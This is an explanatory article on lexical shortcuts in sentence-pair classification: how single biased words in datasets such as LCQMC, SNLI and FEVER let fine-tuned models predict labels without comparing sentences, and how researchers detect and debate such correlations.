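# Lexical shortcuts in sentence-pair classification: how single words stand in for comparing meaning

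## What is sentence-pair classification, and how can a model avoid comparing the sentences?

Sentence-pair classification is a natural language processing task in which a program labels a pair of sentences according to how they relate. The label may indicate whether two questions ask the same thing, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Question-and-answer websites and automated help desks use such classifiers to match a new question with one that already has an answer. Since about 2018, developers have usually built these classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of text (a pretrained model) and training it further on labelled examples of one task.

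The label describes a relation between two sentences, but a classifier can get it right without comparing them. In many training sets, certain words occur mostly with one label, and a model can score well by relying on those words. A lexical shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label from particular words instead of from the relation between the sentences. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from a different task, rating film reviews. If "Spielberg" appears mostly in favourable reviews, a model may predict "positive" wherever the name appears. The paper also catalogues subtler shortcuts, such as those based on an author's style or a text's topics, but single words are the simplest kind and the easiest to count.

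### Three kinds of pair

In question matching, the classifier decides whether two questions ask the same thing (label 1) or not (label 0). *DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes the pair "how to fry eggs" and "how to fry egg noodles", translated from Chinese, where one extra noun makes the label 0. Word order can matter as much as vocabulary. Swapping the cities in "Beijing to Shanghai flights" produces a different question, but swapping the foods in "can I eat fish with egg" does not. What counts as "the same thing" is partly a convention. *LCQMC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses shared intent, which is broader than strict paraphrase.

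Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". With the same premise, the hypothesis "The pitch is empty" would be labelled a contradiction, and "The home team is winning" would be neutral. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat, so Bowman and colleagues adopted the convention that both sentences of a pair describe one scene.

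Fact verification pairs a claim with evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Unlike in NLI, the system has to find the evidence itself. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) divides the work into finding documents, finding sentences within them, and verifying the claim. Only the last step is sentence-pair classification, and even there the evidence can be more than one sentence. To support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs one Wikipedia page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

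### How a model takes in a pair

Much of the research on lexical shortcuts concerns three pretrained models from 2018 and 2019: BERT from Google, ERNIE from Baidu and RoBERTa from Facebook. All three are Transformer encoders, networks that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector per token. They learn from raw text by filling in hidden tokens.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts both sentences into a single sequence, which consists of a special marker, the first sentence, a separator and the second sentence. Each token enters the network as the sum of three vectors, which encode the token, its position and which sentence it belongs to. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds its input from the same parts but splits Chinese text into single characters, so a two-character word becomes two tokens. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) follows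 BERT's fine-tuning procedure.

If the model compares the sentences, it does so through attention. In each layer (BERT's smaller version has 12), attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in the sequence, using weights it computes afresh for each input. The separator does not block this, so the vector for "noodles" in one question can draw on "eggs" in the other, and vice versa. Earlier systems often encoded each sentence alone and then applied attention between the two. Devlin and colleagues point out that putting both sentences in a single sequence merges those stages.

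For the prediction, the classifier uses only the final vector of the opening marker. Call it *C*. Fine-tuning adds a small matrix *W* with one row for each label, and softmax(*CW*ᵀ) turns the products into probabilities that sum to 1. For question matching with the smaller BERT, *W* holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, against some 110 million in the rest of the network, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. It does so to reduce the loss, which for one example is

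loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the correct label).

This formula does not measure attention or whether the second sentence influenced the prediction. Suppose one model reaches a probability of 0.94 by aligning the two questions phrase by phrase, and another reaches it because the opening marker attended to a single informative word. Both have a loss of about 0.06. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a shallow heuristic often gives correct outputs, minimizing the loss does little to make a model learn anything more general.

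The models differ in how much they train on pairs before fine-tuning. BERT's pretraining included a second task, which was to predict whether one passage actually followed another or came from elsewhere. This task does concern the relation between two passages, although a shared topic may often be enough to answer it. RoBERTa's developers dropped the task, and so did the developers of the Chinese RoBERTa in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (2019), which shortcut researchers have fine-tuned for question matching. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports that this Chinese model, despite its name, has the architecture of the larger BERT, with 24 layers and about 330 million parameters.

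### One pair, two routes to the answer

Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, counted how often each word in LCQMC, a Chinese question-matching dataset, occurs with each label. The word 简便 ("handy") occurs in 35 training pairs, and 33 of them have label 1. They call it a biased word because it occurs mostly with one label in the training set. Its biased degree for label 1, the share of its training examples that have that label, is 33/35, or 0.94. Any example that contains at least one biased word is a biased example. This definition depends only on the data, so a pair containing "handy" is a biased example even if its label is 0 and the model compares the questions perfectly.

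The questions "Is there a handy way to peel garlic?" and "What is a handy way of peeling garlic?" are an invented pair in which "handy" stands in for the Chinese word. A careful reader notes that both ask for an easy way to peel garlic, and answers 1. A word-counting rule finds "handy", looks up its count, 33 out of 35, and also answers 1. The answer alone doesn't show which method produced it.

The table shows altered versions of the pair for which the routes give different labels. It also has a column for word overlap, the number of words the two questions share. This is a separate shortcut in which the model predicts label 1 when the questions share many words, here at least half the words of the first question.

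| First question | Second question | Correct label | "Handy" rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a handy way to peel garlic? | What is a handy way of peeling garlic? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a handy way to peel garlic? | Is there a handy way to peel ginger? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a handy way to peel garlic? | Which handy torch fits in a coat pocket? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is there a quick way to peel garlic? | What is a quick way of peeling garlic? | 1 | no answer | 1 |

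If ginger replaces garlic, the correct label changes to 0, but the "handy" rule still predicts 1. A model that makes this mistake may not be using the "handy" rule, because the two questions share seven of their eight words and the overlap rule also predicts 1. The torch pair is better evidence because its questions have almost nothing in common except "handy", so a model that answers 1 there has probably relied on that word.

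The pair with "quick" is a counterfactual edit, a small change that removes a suspected cue but keeps the correct label. If a model outputs 1 with "handy" and 0 with "quick", its first answer depended on the cue. An attribution method scores how much each input word contributed to one prediction. A high score for "handy" and low scores for "garlic" and "ginger" would suggest that the model uses the word rule. A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only one sentence of each pair. It has nothing to compare, so any accuracy beyond guessing must come from cues within that sentence. A bias-only model is restricted so that it can learn only the shortcut, for example by receiving only a list of the words present. Researchers use it to identify the training examples that the shortcut classifies correctly.

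A model that gives label 1 a probability of 33/35 on all 35 of these "handy" pairs, ignoring everything else in them, has an average training loss of 0.22, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This one word removes more than two thirds of the loss. The two exceptions account for about three quarters of what is left, so they provide most of the training signal in these pairs for using anything besides "handy". Even so, the model may not learn to compare the questions, because some other word might account for the exceptions. McCoy and colleagues describe this in NLI. "I don't care" does not entail "I care", although the two share nearly all their words. Such a pair should count against the overlap rule, but a model can fit it with another crude rule, that a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis means contradiction.

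### The datasets

Seven datasets come up repeatedly in this research.

- LCQMC is a Chinese question-matching set with 238,766 training pairs, whose questions come from the community question-answering site Baidu Knows.
- DuQM consists of 10,121 Chinese question pairs that Zhu and colleagues made by inserting, replacing or swapping words in real search queries, keeping only results that people had also typed into the search engine.
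- OPPO is a set of 10,000 Chinese question pairs from XiaoBu, a dialogue application of the company of that name.
- SNLI, the NLI corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 English pairs, with photo captions as premises and hypotheses by crowdworkers.
- MNLI, by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, extends the same method to 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing.
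- FEVER, for fact verification, has 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered, and which other annotators then checked against Wikipedia.
- HANS is an NLI test set that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise and high word overlap therefore misleads: "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

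### Why an ordinary test set does not expose the shortcut

Benchmark makers commonly split one pool of examples at random into a training set and a test set. Test data drawn in the same way as the training data are called in-distribution, and test data drawn differently are called out-of-distribution. After a random split, both sets share the pool's patterns. If "handy" goes with label 1 in 94 per cent of its training pairs, it will do so in roughly 94 per cent of its test pairs, and a rule that predicts label 1 whenever "handy" appears will be right about that often. A classifier that compared the questions but made occasional mistakes could get the same score. The test set includes the few pairs that would distinguish the two, but overall accuracy averages them with thousands of others.

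Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat this as a general problem of machine learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a drawing, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort these drawings by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on the training drawings and on new drawings made the same way, so only people's expectations single out shape as the intended rule. But the location rule fails when a star appears at the top left, and the pixel count fails when the sizes vary.

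An out-of-distribution test can reveal a shortcut only if the change in data affects the cue the shortcut relies on. Half of MNLI's test data comes from five genres that are missing from its training set, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres in much the same way. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the patterns behind the heuristics they study come from this method of collection and not from any one genre. If so, a shortcut learned from the training genres could work just as well on the new ones.

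DuQM is the opposite case. Zhu and colleagues say it is not out-of-domain for a model trained on LCQMC, since both contain everyday questions of the sort people type into a search box. It is still out-of-distribution in the sense that matters here, because its pairs differ by controlled edits and 72 per cent of them have label 0, against 42 per cent in LCQMC's training set. But its makers chose those edits to cover kinds of linguistic change rather than to target particular biased words, so one has to count how often "handy" or any other word occurs with each label to see whether it loses its link with a label in DuQM.

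## Why do single words predict the label, and is every such correlation spurious?

If "handy" predicts label 1 in LCQMC, this is probably because of how people wrote, found or selected the questions, since the word's meaning does not make two questions that contain it more likely to match. Researchers have traced biased words in some datasets to the instructions given to annotators.

### Sentences written to order

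SNLI's crowdworkers were given the labels first and had to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradicting hypothesis for each caption. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found signs that they used quick methods to do this. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out everyone's sex and gives their number less exactly. The neutral one adds a motive for the woman, "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction contains "not".

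Across the dataset, workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", so generic nouns are associated with entailment. Purpose clauses and added details such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite" are associated with neutral hypotheses. "Nobody", "no" and "never" are associated with contradiction, and so is "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Even "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many captions are about dogs.

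Some of this may come from the guidelines. Their worked example paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailment "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral hypothesis about puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely associated with entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. That is plausible, although the evidence is a resemblance between the example and the word counts, not an experiment with different instructions.

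No single writing habit dominates. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2 per cent of the contradicting hypotheses. Workers also wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, which contributes to the word-overlap shortcut. In all, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others.

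An easy way for FEVER's annotators to make a true claim false was to negate it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, counted two-word phrases in the claims. In the training set, evidence refutes 83 per cent of the claims with "did not", 88 per cent of those with "failed to" and 90 per cent of those with "yet to". All three figures are higher in the development set, so a model that learned these phrases would do well there without reading any evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) also attributes the problem to the artificial claims, and describes it as worse than in datasets of naturally occurring claims. But natural claims don't remove the problem, since the claim alone still helps to predict the label in the other fact-checking datasets that the paper examines.

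### Questions found by search

The patterns in LCQMC's questions come from selection, since none of the questions were written for the dataset. Liu and colleagues started with about 50 frequent words from each of several domains, searched Baidu Knows for them, took further search words from the results and searched again. They paired the questions they found into more than five million candidates, then used a distance based on word vectors to measure how much the two questions in each pair differed in meaning. Nearly all pairs below 0.15 matched but were barely reworded, and pairs above 0.45 clearly did not match. They kept the pairs in between and sent a random tenth of them to annotators.

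About 70 per cent of the annotated pairs matched. To reduce the imbalance, Liu and colleagues dropped some low-quality matching pairs and added random non-matching ones. In the final training set, 58 per cent of pairs have label 1, so a word with no link to the label should have a biased degree of about 0.58, compared with 0.94 for "handy".

This procedure could produce biased words in at least two ways. If the searches that turned up "handy" mostly returned rewordings of the same few household questions, the word would appear mostly with label 1, however careful the annotators were. The random pairs have label 0 by design, so any word that is more common in them than in the searched pairs will tend to occur with label 0. Both explanations are conjecture, since Liu and colleagues did not trace individual words.

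More direct evidence comes from an English dataset of the same kind, taken from the question-and-answer site Quora. Its makers also began with too many matching pairs, and they added pairs of "related questions" that do not match. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, tried to predict Quora's labels without using the text of the questions. Their classifier received three counts: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second one does, and how many other questions appear in pairs with both. It was right 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 82.6 per cent for a neural network that read the text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added questions occur only a few times each, so that a rare question signals a non-match.

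A model that reads only text can learn this too. Zhang and colleagues trained one on Quora's pairs, then tested it on 517,970 pairs that each consisted of the same question twice. All of these pairs match, but the model tended to give lower scores to questions that had occurred only once in the dataset. It never received the counts, so it must have inferred them from the wording or memorised particular questions. Four of the six datasets in the study had selection patterns that helped to predict the label.

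### Attempts to collect cleaner data

Deleting the easy examples to remove a bias can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried to collect sentence pairs without having crowdworkers write them. One of their methods automatically paired similar sentences from news text or Wikipedia. Another paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its counterpart in another language. Crowdworkers only labelled these pairs, while other workers wrote hypotheses in the usual way for comparison. Each method had the same budget, which bought about twice as many automatic pairs as written ones because labelling is cheaper than writing.

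The top words for contradiction in the written data included negations: "never", "no", "not" and "any". In the automatically paired Wikipedia sentences, the top words were instead "census", "population" and "2010", and the association was not much weaker. Presumably two sentences that give different census figures tend to contradict each other. Word overlap became a stronger clue to the label. In the paired news sentences, entailed pairs shared 47 per cent of their vocabulary and contradictions 22 per cent, compared with 24 and 18 per cent in the written news data.

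The automatic pairs were also worse for training. With news text, RoBERTa models trained on them averaged 52.8 per cent over nine NLI test sets, against 56.6 for models trained on the written examples. With Wikipedia text, the averages were nearly equal, at 53.8 and 53.6. But when Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the data before training it on other language tasks, the automatic Wikipedia pairs lowered its average on those tasks by 5.3 points and the written ones by only 0.5. They concluded that having people write the examples is still the best of the bad options.

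More skilled writers seem to produce weaker correlations. For the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021), 27 computer science students wrote one part and five of the paper's authors wrote another, with instructions to cover many linguistic phenomena. The word *tidak* ("not") goes with contradiction in 80 per cent of its occurrences in the students' data and 62 per cent in the experts'. Models that saw only the hypothesis also did much worse on the experts' part, but they had trained only on the students' sentences and so could not have learned the experts' own habits. Even 62 per cent is far above the roughly one third expected for an uninformative word.

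### A model of biased writing

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe the effect of all these habits with a simple model. It starts with a pool of examples in which some word appears equally often with label 1 and label 0. A writer draws an example at random. If it has the word and label 0, the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Otherwise, the writer keeps it. Gardner and colleagues offer this process, called rejection sampling, as an approximation of what biased writing produces, not as a description of how writers think.

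Suppose the writer draws 200 examples that contain the word, 100 with each label. All 100 with label 1 survive, and on average 100(1 − *r*) of the others do. Among the survivors, therefore,

*p*(label 1 given the word) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0 this is 0.5, and with *r* = 1 the word never appears with label 0. If a writer rejects one example in ten (*r* = 0.1), it is 1/1.9, or 0.526, and if the writer rejects half of them, it is 1/1.5, or 0.667. For "handy" the starting point is 58 to 42 instead of 50 to 50, and an *r* of about 0.92 gives 33 out of 35.

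A larger dataset would not remove this bias. In a dataset with *n* examples of the word, the observed share of label 1 varies around *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which equals (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*) because *p* = 1/(2 − *r*). The variance shrinks as *n* grows, but *p* does not depend on *n*, so the observed share converges to the wrong value.

| *r* | Expected share of label 1 | Examples with the word | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.5, in standard deviations |
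|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 10,000 | 0.0050 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 100 | 0.047 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 10,000 | 0.0047 | 35 |

The mild bias is indistinguishable from chance in 100 examples but unmistakable in 10,000, where a model can learn it as reliably as a statistician can detect it. Bigger datasets therefore have more words with a detectable bias, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer such words in a 24 per cent sample of SNLI than in the full dataset.

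Hiring more writers can reduce bias in a way that collecting more sentences from the same writers does not. If one writer avoids a word with label 0 and another avoids it with label 1, their biases partly cancel. Adding writers does not remove habits they all share, and an example in the guidelines that every writer reads can easily create such habits.

### The claim that all such correlations are spurious

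The model starts from a pool in which the word gives no information about the label. Gardner and colleagues defend this starting point with the strong claim that, in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, *p*(label 1 given the word) = 0.5 for every word.

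Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. Reviews containing it are more often favourable, and someone who only wants to sort reviews should use that. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic, and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation reflects how often reviewers choose certain phrases, and a test of understanding has to remove it.

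The claim is easier to accept for sentence pairs than for reviews. "Amazing" has a positive meaning, but whether a sentence about a cat contradicts another sentence depends on the other sentence. The definition still treats "cat" and "amazing" alike, and critics have mostly objected to that.

### Pizza, sushi and "isn't"

Eisenstein (2022) tests the claim on a toy language in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Each sentence is a review made up of a food, a linking phrase and an adjective phrase, as in "the pizza / turned out to be / crispy and delicious". The food alone determines what the review is about, while the other two parts determine whether it is favourable.

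A grammar generates the sentences at random. Its top rule chooses a food and a sentiment together:

- pizza and favourable, with probability (1 + α)/4
- sushi and unfavourable, with probability (1 + α)/4
- pizza and unfavourable, with probability (1 − α)/4
- sushi and favourable, with probability (1 − α)/4

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much these reviewers prefer pizza. If α is 0.6, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and 80 per cent of the pizza reviews are favourable. "Pizza" is then a good predictor of sentiment, but changing it to "sushi" in any one review does not change that review's sentiment. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance, a term from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses it for a predictor whose output does not change under such edits. A word that predicts the correct label but has no effect on it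 is the classic case of spurious correlation, and Gardner and colleagues would agree that the correlation should be removed.

In Eisenstein's other counterexample, by contrast, words that help determine the label don't predict it on their own. Two more rules choose the linking phrase and the adjective. A favourable review is either plain and positive ("is great"), with probability β₊, or negated and negative ("isn't disappointing"). An unfavourable review is either plain and negative ("is disappointing"), with probability β₋, or negated and positive ("isn't great"). When both probabilities are one half, the four combinations are equally common, so "great" and "isn't" each occur as often in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones. Both words therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test perfectly, even though changing either one reverses the sentiment.

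That balance is also very unnatural, since people do not say "isn't disappointing" half the time they are pleased. Suppose that favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, and that 95 per cent of the favourable ones and 85 per cent of the unfavourable ones contain no negation. Positive adjectives then appear in 95 per cent of favourable reviews and 15 per cent of unfavourable ones, so a review with such an adjective is favourable with probability 0.95/1.10, or 0.86. A review with a negated linking phrase is favourable only 25 per cent of the time. These correlations follow from ordinary usage, without any careless or primed annotators. Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues focus too narrowly on annotators as the cause.

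The words in the toy language are all uninformative only if α is 0 and β₊ and β₋ are both one half. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so in real text nearly every word will be correlated with the label to some degree. Identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task as well as word counts. Eisenstein would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, because these correlations are the most likely to fail on other data. For example, a correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews would fail among reviewers who dislike pizza, and they are easy to find, whereas it is hard to find reviewers who use "amazing" to mean bad.

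### The limits of balancing

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept for the sake of argument that every single-word correlation is spurious, and consider a toy training set that has none. It contains four phrases, of which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is perfectly balanced. But a model can memorise the two-word phrases instead of learning what "not" does. It will then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good".

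If single words should be balanced because context can reverse their meaning, so should pairs of words. But in this set the pairs carry all the information, so adding examples until "not good" is positive half the time would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing at some level in between would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

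They doubt that one should look for it anyway. Readers rely on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to get a present or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These correlations have exceptions, such as an unwelcome present, but a model without them would understand less. This argument works better for some tasks than for others. The label in fact verification depends on the evidence supplied. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019 and false afterwards. A verifier that relies on facts learned in training will misjudge the claim for one of those periods. A model also loses no general knowledge about the world if it fails to learn that "handy" predicts a match.

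Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset makers filter out whatever current models find easy, and larger models soon solve the rest. On HellaSWAG, a filtered test of commonsense sentence completion, the best score rose from 47 per cent at release to 93 per cent within about two years. They take this rise as a sign that models keep finding subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if the models had got better at the task, so the benchmark results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

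### Three mechanisms behind a correlation

If a correlation's origin matters, it helps to sort the origins. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three.

- In a label-generated feature, the label comes first and leads to the word. SNLI's negations fit this, since the worker had to write a contradiction and reached for "not".
- In confounding, a common cause influences both the word and the label. Eisenstein's pizza is an example if the reviewers' tastes determine both what they write about and how they rate it.
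- In selection bias, word and label are unrelated in the wider population, but both affect which examples enter the dataset. Quora's added pairs probably belong here. So, taken literally, does the rejection-sampling model, although Gardner and colleagues use it to describe the results of writing as well.

The word counts can look identical in all three cases. Grunenwald and colleagues wanted to know whether one training method could deal with all of them. Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimization instead keeps the data in separate groups, called environments, and looks for a predictor that suits every group at once. In the version they used, the training objective is

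Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1.

Here *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e*, Φ is the model's output score, *w* is a dummy multiplier and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive if scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment. Suppose a word predicts the label correctly 70 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. A model that gives the predicted label a probability of 80 per cent whenever the word appears is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. A cue that is equally reliable in every environment adds no penalty.

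Grunenwald and colleagues built each mechanism into three collections of texts: book reviews, news articles and film plots. They then tested on data where the shortcut favoured the wrong label. Invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with a label-generated cue, it raised accuracy from 11.7 to 67.2 per cent. It scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on data where the shortcut still worked. They conclude that a shortcut's origin matters less than whether the environments differ enough to expose it.

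That is encouraging, but the experimental conditions were favorable. The researchers set the shortcut's strength in each environment, and for the label-generated cue they inserted artificial tokens. They trained only a final linear layer on a fixed language model, and each input was a single text, not a pair. For NLI, they cite earlier work that found little benefit when MNLI's natural genres served as the environments. That would make sense if the crowdworkers' habits were much the same in every genre. The finding is also consistent with the warning in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that a remedy designed for one causal structure may do badly on another.

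### A definition that works in practice

Defining spurious words as all words correlated with the label is too broad, since it includes "amazing" along with "cat". A purely causal definition can be just as broad. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) analyzes features by whether they are sufficient for the label, meaning roughly that adding the feature to a text would produce that label. Context can override almost any word, so a strict reading would make almost every word spurious, and the paper therefore treats sufficiency as a matter of degree.

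A correlation between a word and a label is spurious if it comes from how the data were gathered, so that another reasonable way of gathering them could weaken or reverse it without changing the task. Finding a correlation doesn't establish that it is spurious. The way to check is to change the word while preserving the relation between the sentences and see whether the correct label stays the same. For pairs, this usually means editing both sentences, since changing "garlic" to "ginger" in only one question also changes the correct label. Replacing "handy" with "quick" in both leaves the label unchanged, so the link between "handy" and label 1 counts as spurious.

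Negation remains a hard case. Removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the word is real evidence, and Eisenstein admits that neither criterion gives a reason to treat it differently from an adjective. How strong that evidence looks depends on the dataset. In IndoNLI, *tidak* ("not") pointed to contradiction more often in the students' sentences than in the experts', although the grammar was the same. A model may properly use the word together with the premise, but if it answers "contradiction" from the word alone, it has learned how the students wrote rather than how the two sentences relate.

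## How are biased words found in a dataset?

To find biased words, researchers first count how many training pairs with each label contain each word. In LCQMC, 简便 ("handy") appears in 33 pairs with label 1 and 2 with label 0. Researchers use several formulas to turn such counts into a score. These formulas can rank the same words in opposite orders, mostly because they treat rare words differently.

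Researchers must choose what counts as a word and whether to count repeats. Written Chinese has no spaces, so Du and colleagues first used a program to divide the text into words, whereas ERNIE receives single characters. Du and colleagues counted each pair containing a word once, even if the word appeared in it several times. Gardner and colleagues, working on SNLI, counted every appearance. In question matching, counting every appearance would probably give extra weight to matching pairs, because a word in one question is more likely to appear in the other if the two have the same meaning.

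### Biased degree and pointwise mutual information

The simplest score is the biased degree, the share of the training examples containing a word *w* that have a label *c*.

For question matching, Du and colleagues call a word *w* biased if it occurs in at least 3 training examples and its degree for one of the labels is at least 0.8. "Handy" qualifies with a degree of 0.94. 漂浮 ("float") also qualifies. It occurs in only five pairs, but all of them have label 0, so its degree is 1.00.

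The degree takes no account of how common the label is. In LCQMC's training set, label 1 has a base rate (its share of all pairs) of 58.0 per cent, so a degree of 0.6 for label 1 would be unremarkable. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) includes the base rate:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*)) ] = log [ *p*(*c* given *w*) / *p*(*c*) ].

Here *p*(*c* given *w*) is the biased degree and *p*(*c*) is the base rate. With natural logarithms, "handy" has a PMI of log(0.943/0.580), or 0.49, for label 1. A word with no link to the label has a PMI of 0.

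For a given label, PMI ranks words in the same order as the degree does, since *p*(*c*) is the same for every word. It therefore has the same weakness. A word that occurs in only one pair, with label 1, gets a PMI of 0.54 and ranks above "handy".

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing, which means adding a constant (100 in their case) to every count before computing the score. For "handy", 33 out of 35 becomes 133 out of 235, or 0.566. Smoothing the counts for all of LCQMC's other words too moves the overall share of label 1 from 0.580 to about 0.516, and the PMI of "handy" drops from 0.49 to 0.09.

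The constant 100 worked well enough on two large NLI datasets, where the aim was to find cues that were both strong and reasonably common, but nothing in the data shows that it is the right value. In MNLI, for example, it turned up "some", "yes" and "something" for entailment, and "because" and "popular" for neutral. On LCQMC, it would push "handy" far down the list.

### Local mutual information

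Schuster and colleagues wanted phrases that were frequent as well as skewed, so they used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the frequency of the combination:

LMI(*w*, *c*) = *p*(*w*, *c*) · log [ *p*(*c* given *w*) / *p*(*c*) ].

They estimated *p*(*w*, *c*) as the number of times *w* occurs with label *c*, divided by the number of occurrences of all words or phrases in the dataset. LCQMC's training pairs average 12.4 words, for a total of about 2.96 million word occurrences. The score for "handy" is therefore (33 / 2,960,000) × 0.485, or 5.4 millionths. The divisor is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking within a dataset.

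A hypothetical word shows the effect of the extra factor. It occurs in 20,000 LCQMC pairs, and 62 per cent of them have label 1, only four points above the base rate. Its PMI is 0.07, a seventh of the PMI for "handy", but its LMI is 277 millionths, about 50 times the LMI for "handy".

LMI rankings therefore begin with very common words. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top 5 per cent of the ranking typically consists of function words, negations, punctuation and numbers. *FaVIQ* (2021) reports that the top two-word phrases for refuted claims in FEVER include "is only" and "incapable of", which clearly reflect how annotators altered claims. The top phrases for supported claims include "of the" and "in a", and it is much harder to know what to do about these.

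Fact-verification researchers often use LMI to check whether a new dataset has weaker cues than FEVER. *FaVIQ* does this for 188,000 claims derived from questions people asked to get information. Its LMI scores are much lower than FEVER's, and its top phrases are mostly the same for both labels. *AmbiFC* (2021), another set of claims derived from real questions, considers only phrases that occur more than 50 times, even though LMI already favours frequent phrases.

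LMI does not indicate whether a skew could be due to chance. One way to check is to look for the same phrases in data not used in the ranking. *Fool Me Twice* (2021), which presents a dataset collected through a game, found no phrase that strongly predicted refutation in both its training and development sets, whereas FEVER has many such phrases. This check can rule out chance correlations, but it can't show that a correlation is harmless, because the same writers produced both sets.

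### A significance test

Gardner and colleagues replaced the arbitrary cut-offs with a statistical test. Suppose a word has no link with a label, and let *p*₀ be the share of its occurrences that one would then expect to have that label. If the word occurs *n* times and the observed share is *p̂*, the test computes

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* ).

The numerator is the size of the skew. The denominator is how much the share would typically vary by chance, and it shrinks as *n* grows. A small skew in a common word can therefore give a higher *z* than a large skew in a rare one.

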